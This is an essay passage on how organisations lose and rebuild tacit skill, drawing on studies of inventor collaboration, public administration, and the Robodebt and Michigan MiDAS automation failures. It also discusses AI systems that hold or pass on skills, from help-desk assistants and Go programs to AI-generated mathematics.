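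Losing a collaborator permanently has a larger effect. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger with 13,350 collaborators of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the surviving collaborators were earning 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their output of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15 per cent lower.

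The gap grew over the years, so it was more than a brief disruption. Inventors who had merely worked for the same firm as the person who died had no measurable losses. They produced slightly more patents, perhaps because a promotion or a budget became available.

Jaravel and colleagues considered two reasons why a partner might be hard to replace. The two people may suit each other, in which case survivors should recover sooner if their field has many other inventors. Or the partnership may become more valuable as the two learn to work together. Survivors with more potential partners nearby found new ones faster, but their earnings and patents fell just as much as other survivors' did. The loss was roughly twice as large when the first joint patent was four years older. Jaravel and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as proof of cause, but the results fit the second explanation much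 better.

If that is right, hiring talented replacements solves only part of the problem, because each new partnership starts from the beginning. Other findings from the same study are somewhat reassuring for a manager choosing which experts to retain. Losing a higher-earning collaborator hurt inventors most, while losing one who earned less had no clear effect, although the estimates for these smaller groups were imprecise. Inventors who lost a close partner still produced most of what would have been expected without the loss.

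In all these studies, the organisation kept running while one thing changed, such as a partner dying or a surgeon working in an unfamiliar operating theatre. In a restart after a long hiatus, nearly all the working relationships are missing at once. The damage might be much greater than the sum of the separate losses, since nobody would be there to cover for the missing people, but none of these studies measured that.

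### Which ten people to keep

In a hypothetical office, fifty people work in five teams of ten. Each team has one person in each of the same ten roles, so everyone has one regular counterpart in each of the other nine roles. A complete team contains 45 working relationships, one for each pair of members. The organisation can afford to keep ten people.

| Which ten people stay | Roles still filled | Working relationships kept |
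| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people at random | About 7 of 10 | About 8 |
| One random person from each role | 10 of 10 | About 9 |
| One complete team | 10 of 10 | 45 |

If the ten people are chosen at random, the chance that all five people in a given role leave is about 31 per cent, so about three of the ten roles end up empty. Choosing one person from each role fills every role but preserves hardly any more relationships. Any two of those ten people have a one in five chance of having been regular counterparts, so on average 9 of the 45 possible pairs are existing relationships. Choosing the best person in each role gives the same result if the best people are scattered evenly across the teams. That group would have the strongest person in every specialty, but most of its members would be new to one another.

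The example exaggerates the advantage of keeping a complete team in some ways. People in a real office often deal with several colleagues in each role, and if everybody had worked with everybody, any choice of one person per role would keep all 45 relationships. Some relationships also hardly matter. If the five teams dealt with different kinds of case, an organisation that kept only one complete team would lose the other four teams' knowledge.

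Relationships also disappear faster than people, since each one ends when either person leaves. If a tenth of a retained team of ten left each year and nobody replaced them, about six people would remain after five years, but only about 16 of the original 45 relationships. A reserve therefore has to recruit while its experienced members are still there.

It also matters how the organisation uses the reserve to rebuild the office. Sending two experts to each of five new teams would keep only five of the 45 relationships within a team, losing most of what the reserve was kept to preserve. The organisation could instead bring newcomers into the existing team and split it once they had learned the work. This would be slower at first, but newcomers could see the whole job and not only two experts' parts of it. The radio experiment suggests that newcomers should then stay with the people they learned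 beside.

### When a few people are enough

A reserve that could restart such an office would need at least one person from every role, including the junior roles that a list of the best experts would leave out. The members would need to have worked together and to keep doing so, because people who sit in separate departments and meet once a year don't practise their routines or their transactive memory. They would also need time to teach, since ten experts who had to train forty newcomers while handling the office's whole caseload would probably do both badly.

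A smaller reserve of experts can be enough when one person does most of the job. Someone who can build a kayak or hang a sapphire crystal can show a newcomer every step. Colonoscopy is similar, since finding a polyp depends mainly on the doctor. A hospital that kept a few doctors in practice without AI could plausibly use them to retrain the others, with its nurses, equipment and appointments still in place. A few people can also preserve much of the know-how in a job like the Navy's, where everyone senior has done the junior work.

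Some organisations could also manage with few experts because they do not need to recover the old way of working. If the result is easy to check, newcomers can invent their own routines and use the experts to tell them when something has gone wrong. An office that decides benefit claims has less freedom to do this. A new team might well work smoothly while deciding similar claims differently from the old team, and its members would have no obvious sign of the change.

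## How far public administration depends on unwritten judgement

The more of each benefit decision the written rules settle, the less a new team's decisions would differ from the old team's. Scholars of government have long disagreed about how much the rules settle. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* came out shortly after his death in 1920, described the modern office as a place where trained officials apply general rules and record their work in files. The post is separate from the person who holds it, so when an official leaves, a trained successor can use the files to continue the work. Weber thought a fully established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy.

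If Weber was right that administration rests on written rules and records, a government that kept the law, the manuals and the case files could close an office for a generation and reopen it with newly trained staff. He did recognise that officials also learn from experience in the service, and thought this knowledge gave them power over outsiders. But the offices he described never closed, so new staff could always learn from senior officials.

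The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave a very different account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have a lot of discretion over how rules apply to each case. There are too many rules to apply in full, some of them conflict, and nobody has time to look into every case properly. Officials cope by developing habits, such as checking some kinds of claim and waving others through. Lipsky argued that officials' habits "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

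Chang and Brewer (2022) point out the paradox that officials with so much discretion also work under dense rules. The rules create some of that discretion, because an official who cannot apply them all has to choose which to apply. On Lipsky's account, a government that kept only the rules would lose part of its actual policy.

### What practised officials know

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge gained from long experience of a particular place or task. His best evidence that formal rules depend on it is the work-to-rule strike. When Paris taxi drivers want to put pressure on the authorities, they all obey the traffic code to the letter, and traffic stops. Traffic normally flows because drivers know when to depart from the code. Strikers also withhold goodwill, though, so a work-to-rule strike doesn't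 show how much of the disruption comes from losing their practical knowledge.

In *"Knowing" the Rules*, Hendrik Wagenaar (2004) built a theory of administrative work around the story of one mid-level official in the Dutch Immigration Office. He identified four elements of the official's practical judgement: contextuality, acting, knowing and interacting. The official has to act on the situation at hand, usually with other people and before everything is clear, and knowing the rules is only part of doing that well. One official's story cannot show how common this kind of work is, but it describes what a manual would have to capture.

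The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he described how staff under pressure slip into narrow roles. Some became indifferent and simply processed people, some put all their energy into caring for a few clients, and others looked mainly for cheats. He thought an office worked better when it had a mixture of these types, because colleagues with different leanings argued with one another. A new team made up mostly of people looking for cheats could therefore follow the same manual but treat clients more harshly.

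### One claim, step by step

Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, reported the case of a woman named Martin, who worked part-time while drawing unemployment benefit. She had to report her pay every week but was paid every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and the state's computer treated the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

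Suppose she earned $100 in one week and $300 in the next, and reported $200 for each. A computer comparing the two records will find $100 too much in the first week and $100 too little in the second. An official who has seen many fortnightly payrolls would probably notice that the errors cancel out and guess why. Somebody could write a rule to check whether the figures agree over two weeks, but only after noticing the problem.

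The official must then decide which record to trust. Employers make mistakes too, and the official may know from experience that this employer's returns are often wrong. Once the facts are settled, working out whether Martin was overpaid is arithmetic again. But fraud also requires intent, which no record contains. The official must weigh how she explained herself, whether the form was clear, and whether she gained anything, and then decide whether to correct the figures, ask for a small repayment or send the case to an investigator.

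In most claims, the records agree and the rules are enough to decide the outcome, so unwritten judgement may matter in only a small share of cases. But mistakes in those cases do the most harm.

Researchers know less than one might expect about how officials handle difficult cases. Wagenaar complained in 2004 that little was known about what administrators' work involves, and Bartels (2018), in *Policy as Practice*, thought later studies had made this less true. But Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, a study based on fieldwork in Norway's welfare agency, found that little was known about how caseworkers get from the information they receive to a decision. A government could not expect to find that step recorded in its archives either.

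### Different buyers under the same rules

If rules settled everything, it would not matter which official applied them. Public purchasing in Russia is a good test of this, because federal law sets the same rules for every public body that spends more than about $35,000 on a purchase, and tells all of them to pay as little as possible. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million purchases of standard goods by schools, hospitals, ministries and other bodies between 2011 and 2016. They used the wording of the contracts to make sure they were comparing prices for the same item.

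Many officials bought for several bodies, and many bodies used several officials, so the three researchers could see what happened to prices when a body changed its buyer. When a body switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, prices fell by 18 per cent on average, and they rose by about as much after the opposite switch. The individual official and the organisation together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices, with each contributing about half of that. Better buyers tended to set lower maximum prices and attract more bidders.

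Even the effect of a new rule depended on who applied it. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers in public purchasing. If a domestic rival had taken part, a winning bidder who offered foreign goods received only 85 per cent of the bid. The policy cut prices by 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, and by 0.7 per cent when the most effective quarter did.

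These are large differences for a job that consists of buying ordinary goods at auction, which ought to be among the most rule-bound in government. But the 39 per cent figure can't be read as a measure of unwritten skill, because it includes differences in effort and honesty and leaves out any skill that all the buyers share. Best and colleagues did find signs that corruption was not the main cause of the differences. Some of what good buyers do, such as setting a lower maximum price, would also be easy to put in a manual. Still, the half attributed to the organisation suggests that a government restarting this work could not restore its old performance just by hiring the best individual buyers.

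### From the counter to the software

The Dutch student grant system shows how a government can take judgement out of a job. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials used to decide each grant personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

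Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject computer-generated proposals. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. Only students who lodged an objection had their cases decided by a person, in a department that had kept a few of the old kind of official.

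Discretion had moved to the people who wrote the software. They had to decide what vague terms in the law meant, and each choice applied to every student at once. A court rejected one of these choices, about travel expenses.

A government that had to take over the work by hand would need people who could apply the 1986 rules, which is much easier to learn than the judgement of the official who noticed the car. Automation can therefore make a job easier to recover, if legislators first rewrite the rules so that they require little judgement. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found that decisions were of better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them. But unusual cases are treated worse. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing, but under the automated system the fine was fixed.

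Both examples come from agencies that handle huge numbers of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later described agencies that had gone on to use data science to decide where to direct their efforts. Staff can also lose knowledge of the software designers' choices. If nobody recorded why the software treats travel expenses in a particular way, later staff may reproduce the result without knowing whether that treatment was a policy or a mistake.

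### Averaging in Australia and Michigan

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The rate of benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a year. The software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

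Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefit for the other half, would have earned A$2,000 a fortnight and then nothing. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. They would owe money unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes from payslips five years old. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes data that the social security expert Peter Whiteford analysed for the later inquiry, which showed that almost nobody who had earnings while on benefit had completely stable ones.

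Before Robodebt, compliance officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often when the recipient agreed that the result was right. According to Royal Commission extracts reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers had also examined the file, talked to the recipient and asked employers for information. They had reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments. Robodebt started from 866,857 possible overpayments over three years and was meant to involve as few staff as possible.

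The Commission concluded from the pilot that about 60 per cent of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably wrong. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Missing judgement was only part of the failure. The written law already required officials to look at income fortnight by fortnight, so a clerk who followed it mechanically would have avoided the mistake. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the two departments were preparing the scheme for Cabinet, and that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. Managers were also under heavy pressure to save money.

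Experienced staff could have checked the computer's results. Some had warned that data-matching would lead to incorrect debts, and one told a journalist in 2017 that officers were not allowed to compare the results with evidence already on file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended properly consulting frontline staff, having senior staff spend time on the front line, and studying whether to set up an internal training college.

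Michigan made much the same mistake independently. From October 2013 to August 2015 its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The most quoted error rate, 93 per cent, comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed cases and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

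| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | About 70 per cent |

Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, though the computer may have sent investigators a different kind of case. In most of the reversals, the claimant had received too much money but had not tried to cheat. No record could settle the question of intent in Martin's case.

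But 44 per cent is still a terrible result for a process that involved a person. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier progress report on cases with some staff involvement, provides part of the explanation. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter. The investigators evidently used the same bad method as the software, and human involvement adds little when officials have to follow a bad method.

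Other factors made the errors much more damaging. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, describes a penalty of 400 per cent on top of repayment, notices sent to addresses several years out of date, and a 30-day appeal limit that applied even to people who had never received the notice. The state had laid off many of its staff. Records in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing data, so the agency often accused people on incomplete information. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, adds that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

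### Caseworkers with AI

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules. Newer AI systems can read case notes and answer questions about policy, and governments mostly say they use them to help officials. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, reports that about 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees and that trained staff keep the authority to decide. But many of the systems turn professional expertise into fixed workflows and criteria, much as the Dutch computers did, and few entries show a completed impact assessment. The register contains what departments say about their systems, so it cannot show how often an official overrules one.

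AI can help with the written part of the job. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial in which a chatbot improved the accuracy of American caseworkers by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains on the hardest client scenarios. The chatbot also summarised dense manuals in plain language. Use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The accuracy gains support Lipsky's point that officials cannot keep all the rules in their heads, and suggest that some of what looks like deep experience is familiarity with long manuals.

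*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which keeps a plan of goals for each family and day-to-day notes on the case. Language models could trace themes through the notes but could not reliably pick out what was relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers concluded that this takes discretion grounded in social work practice. Much stronger models have come out since the tests, so the result may no longer hold for AI. It is still useful evidence about the notes, because newcomers reading the same archive would face the same problem.

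Officials who keep the final say may still exercise it differently when they use AI. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI changes how discretion is organised more than whether it exists. It cites caseworkers who said predictive scores drew their attention to easier clients, because helping those clients made their work look more efficient. Each decision might be defensible, but a pattern in who gets help is the sort of unwritten policy that Lipsky thought officials made. None of this research tested how well officials would decide without AI after using it for several years.

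### What a public office has that a weapons laboratory lacks

A nuclear weapons designer might wait years to see a design tested, and no American designer has seen a test since 1992. A benefits official can decide many claims in a day, so a new team would get a lot of practice quickly, and people who receive bad decisions have a reason to complain. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them. That rate is embarrassing, but it also means there were many corrections to learn from.

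Appeals expose some mistakes more often than others, however. People who get too much money rarely appeal, and neither do people whose notice went to an old address. A team that learned only from appeals might become too generous without noticing, or stay too harsh towards people who don't complain.

Public offices also keep records of past decisions that their own staff can read. Newcomers can decide old cases without seeing the results, then compare their decisions with the originals. But if the files contain only outcomes and standard paragraphs, newcomers will learn what the old team decided and have to guess why.

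Perhaps the largest advantage public administration has in recovering lost skills is that the same kind of work usually continues somewhere else. Michigan hired Michelle Beebe, who had directed Utah's unemployment insurance programme, and got help from a national centre that state agencies run with the federal government. No country could hire the head of a friendly nation's bomb programme so easily. But this source of expertise disappears if every state automates the same job at about the same time, and many American states have already bought similar systems.

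Some of what officials know concerns particular people and places, and no other state can supply it. An experienced official may know which employers answer letters, which charity can get a frightened client to the office, and which colleague to ask. Michigan's reviewers needed weekly wage figures to settle old cases and often struggled to get them from employers. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes a benefits system that moved applications to a central call centre, where inexperienced staff had to handle complex calls and millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 per cent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

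Trust is even harder to preserve. An official deciding a claim like Martin's needs the claimant to open the letter, bring her payslips and explain herself honestly. Someone the agency has wrongly accused of fraud may do none of these things, which would leave even a well-trained new official with less information than the old one had. Kohl reported in 2024 that Michigan was still taking money from the wages of some people who had missed the appeal deadline.

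### From speeding fines to child protection

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish laws with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into software fairly easily, from laws that list goals and interests for an official to weigh. This distinction is a good start for grading public functions, but the Michigan cases show that an if/then rule can still depend on facts that are hard to establish, such as what somebody intended. One could test how rule-bound a function is by giving the same files to trained officials from different offices and measuring how often they agree. More agreement would indicate more rule-bound work, unless the officials had all learned the same mistake.

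Nobody has run this test across government. The order below is a judgement based on the cases above, from mostly rule-bound to mostly judgement-based.

| Function | What the written rules settle | Where judgement enters | How mistakes come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding fines from cameras | Almost everything | Appeals | Drivers object |
| Student grants under a detailed law | Who qualifies and for how much | Objections and odd family circumstances | Students object |
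| Buying standard goods | The procedure, and that the lowest bid wins | Describing the item, setting a maximum price, attracting bidders | Comparing prices with other buyers |
| Benefit claims with irregular earnings | How income affects the payment | Finding out who earned what, and when | Appeals, mostly from people who got too little |
| Benefit fraud | The penalty, and that there must be intent | Deciding whether the person meant to deceive | Appeals, if the notice arrives |
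| Child protection | Duties, deadlines and general goals | Which facts matter, how great the danger is, when to step in | Slowly, and sometimes never |

For the first two, Weber's account is nearly right, and a government with the rules and some trained staff could probably restart the work within months. Lipsky's account fits child protection much better. A new team would have the law and the files but would need to work beside experienced people for years. It would also get little feedback on how well it was doing. Benefit work falls between them. Newcomers could soon handle routine claims, but disputed earnings and suspected fraud would need staff who had handled such cases before.

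How much a government function depends on judgement can change, because a legislature can make it more rule-bound by deciding that fewer circumstances count. The Netherlands did this with speeding fines, and few people would want the old procedure back. Doing the same with child protection would mean telling officials to ignore facts about a child.

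## Skills held by AI systems, including practices no person ever had

When Dutch officials automated student grants, programmers wrote each rule into the software, so anyone could later read the code to see what they had decided. An AI model that learns from examples contains no such rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well, and nobody can yet translate the weights into instructions a person could follow.

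MacKenzie and Spinardi could assume that files alone cannot pass on unwritten skill, because only people had such skill then. Nobody has put a trained model's skill into words, but its weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. This is true whichever of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge the same skill would be in a person.

Unlike Mississippi's paramedics, a model doesn't resign, and its weights don't degrade with disuse. It could sit unused for thirty years and then work as before, if somebody had kept a computer and software able to run it. An organisation that only rents a model can still lose the use of it if the supplier withdraws it, and a model trained on this year's benefit rules will make more mistakes as the rules change. Money and retraining can usually fix these problems, even if nobody remembers how to do the work.

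An AI system can keep performing a task after no one is left who can do it. An office might have a model that decides claims well, with perfect copies in three data centres, but no staff who could decide a difficult claim.

### An assistant that spread good habits

The clearest evidence that a model can pick up unwritten skill from some workers and pass it to others comes from a software company's help desk. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat from small American businesses. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time finding out what was wrong. The best agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem.

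From late 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model. Its developer had trained it on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the company rated the agent a top performer. The assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore these suggestions.

Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, and agents with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats and found that the weaker agents had begun to write more like the stronger ones.

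The comparison is fairly good but not perfect. Agents got the assistant at different times because trainers were few and the budget was limited, so the three economists could compare those who had it with colleagues still waiting. However, managers chose the order. Some of the gain may also have come from the links to documents, which have little to do with unwritten habits. The change in wording suggests that habits spread too.

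When the software failed and the suggestions stopped, agents who had been using it still did better than before they got it, especially those who had used it longest and followed it most closely. They had apparently learned from the suggestions as an apprentice learns from a master, by seeing many good examples while working. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less with an assistant, but some of them let it write everything, whereas the agents stayed in charge of every chat.

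*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports another field experiment, at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the best customer service agents rated every benefit of an AI assistant lower than the weakest agents did. This would be expected if the assistant mostly suggested what the best agents already did.

Contact centres need some way to preserve these habits because, by industry estimates, 60 per cent of their agents leave each year. The model retains the habits after the agents leave, but only those from the years when its developer trained it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents increasingly followed the model's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If the best agents stop working out their own answers, later models will have fewer original solutions to learn from and may handle new problems worse.

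### Moves that people had not thought of

The help desk could return to its old practice because people had invented it. The company had the transcripts, and some of the agents who wrote them still worked there. AI systems have also developed practices that nobody had before, and people have since learned some of them.

The board game Go is the best-documented example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move it chose as its 37th in the second game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the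 world's top player. Ke had already concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Players began to study the programs. According to research described in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of human moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became available for free. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in under two years, with younger players gaining most. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, and that players had to work with one themselves to benefit.

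Shin and colleagues (2023) found that better decisions went together with more novel moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports, from a replay of 300 years of human games, that players' moves quickly grew more like the program's from 2017 on. The two findings are compatible because a move can be new to human players and still come from the program.

People learned only a small part of what the Go programs could do. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their chance of beating one another, no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. The Elo formula gives a player rated 3,900 about one win in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero.

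Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for concepts that human players did not already use. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving them. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only people or only machines have. The experiment transferred a little of the machine-only knowledge to people. But it tested only four players, and solving positions chosen to show a concept is easier than recognizing when to use it in a game.

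### A mathematical method that people made their own

Mathematicians took up another AI invention within weeks. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that needs about n^2.81 steps for large tables, and by 2024 people had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

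*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler proof on 9 November and listed seven other papers that had already simplified or extended the result. Among these, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave explicit methods, whereas OpenAI had proved that such fast methods exist without spelling one out. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that the ingredients of its version of the argument cannot give a better exponent.

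Pass's version shows how completely people have put the idea into words. Suppose that somebody needs the product of one polynomial, A, with each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P(c+1). That would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Pass multiplies A by only c combinations: P₁ − zP₂, then P₂ − zP₃, and so on. He multiplies the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and adds them up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

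A × P₁ − z^c × A × P(c+1)

If c is large enough, these two products involve different powers of z, so anyone can read off both. The first of the c results then gives A × P₂, the next gives A × P₃, and so on. A still larger c leaves a gap between the two products, and Pass uses the gap to carry the useful part of one more. So c multiplications yield c + 2 results. By repeating the trick in many variables he gets as close as he likes to an exponent of

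(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The denominator is the gain from the two extra results, and the numerator is the computation added by the longer polynomials needed to get them. When c is 10, the exponent is about 2.367, lower than people had managed by 2024. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4.

Nobody will use this to multiply real tables, because the fixed overhead is enormous. But the idea now belongs to people as much as to any machine, and someone who had never used AI could learn it from the papers. The researchers had help from AI. Pass writes that the main ideas behind his constructions are his own, but that he used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study OpenAI's paper and learn about the problem. So his paper is good evidence that an expert with an AI tutor can learn what AI has discovered, and weaker evidence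 that an expert without one can.

### What the learners had in common

In all three cases, learners could tell when they were right. A Go player wins or loses, a chess player's move either matches a far stronger program's choice or doesn't, and a proof either holds or has a gap. Learners also had something to study: millions of possible practice games against a program, positions that researchers had selected, or a complete written argument. They were already experts, so the grandmasters needed to add a few concepts to what they knew, and the mathematicians had spent years on related problems.

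Benefit decisions offer much less of this, because appeals miss many mistakes and the files may not give reasons. The learners might also be newcomers if the office had stopped employing experienced officials years before.

Newcomers at the help desk also learned from a model, but they learned habits that other people already had, and the company measured how many problems they solved.

### Inventions that nobody has learned

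On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, an early example of AI producing methods faster than people can absorb them. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) attributes specialists' difficulty in reading them to their length and density. Some run to 170 or 200 pages, and many arguments are so dense that a reader has to trace a single idea through several sections.

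Xie searched 38 of the 372 groups for new methods that people could reuse. One method, from a proof about the size of logic circuits, led to a stronger result than the original manuscript had stated. The search depended on AI, which did a separate reading for each group.

People can overlook a result even when they publish it themselves. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that 9/4 is the best possible exponent. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the proof also solved a different problem, open since the 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to tell whether every item in a list is different. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this solution, which two outside mathematicians found by reading the proof.

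These proofs are explicit knowledge that people have not yet read. Anyone with the training and enough time could learn them, today or in fifty years. A skill that exists only as a model's weights is a harder case. Most of AlphaGo Zero's ability is still like this, since players who have studied such programs for years would lose nearly every game against it. An organisation might not know that it depends on such a skill. A model deciding claims might get good results by responding to a pattern in the data that no official had noticed, much as the original Fogbank worked because of an impurity nobody had recognised.

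### Rebuilding games after the builders leave

Human Go benefited from AI because players kept playing one another and had better teachers. A community of hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games had a very different experience in 2026.

Companies normally sell games only as programs that computers can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists reconstruct readable code from these programs so that they can move a game to a new machine, modify it, find glitches or replace code that may be lost. In the strictest version, called matching decompilation, the new code must produce the same program as the original when a computer translates it. This can be checked automatically, without human judgement.

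Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. The work needed people with different skills, and the website decomp.dev encouraged them by showing how much of each game was finished. In October the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was closing. Recent models could do the work far faster with human guidance and review, and Encounter wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

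Speed was only part of the problem. Some people used AI to finish projects that others had spent years on, and contributed nothing back. Others rushed out barely working versions of games while the original volunteers were still at work. Encounter could no longer tell which projects were led by people, and thought the progress figures had become an empty competition. The site still tracks existing projects on their own pages but no longer accepts new ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*). McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups have given up.

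In 2015, recovering a game's lost source code took a team of enthusiasts several years. Now one person with an AI subscription can make a large start on it. This weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's premise that recovering a lost ability need not be easier than acquiring it was, at least for products that a computer can check against an original. But this recovers the code, not the human skill of rebuilding it. People who practiced that skill have lost their meeting place and much of their reason to continue, and newcomers have lost an obvious place to learn.

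Nobody has counted how many people can still do this work unaided. The community's decline is recent, so its experienced members have had little time to forget their skills, and some members may regroup elsewhere. Still, the episode casts doubt on the idea that easy reinvention will keep people in practice, because people have less reason to learn how to get a result without AI when AI can easily recover it.

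### Going back to the old way

An organisation that wanted people to take over from an AI system could go back to the way people did the work before. The old manuals and case files might survive, and some retired staff might be willing to teach. But the other work surrounding this work has changed.

The number of decisions usually grows when each one takes less work. Robodebt started with more than 14 times as many possible overpayments a year as Australian compliance officers had been reviewing. Australia was better off without most of the extra debts. But if the extra decisions are good and people have come to rely on them, a government that brought back the old office would have to hire many times the old staff or turn most of the cases away.

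Speed causes a similar problem. If a system decides housing support in minutes, landlords may stop holding flats for applicants who have to wait six weeks. Connected systems also change. An application form may drop questions officials used to rely on, because the AI system takes the answers from payroll data, which may arrive in a format no person could read through. The old practice would then fail even if the new staff followed it perfectly.

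Competition can have the same effect. A Go professional who went back to the openings of 2015 would face opponents who had spent years studying with Go programs. An insurer's fraud team that returned to its old methods might face fraudsters who use AI.

### Learning the AI's way

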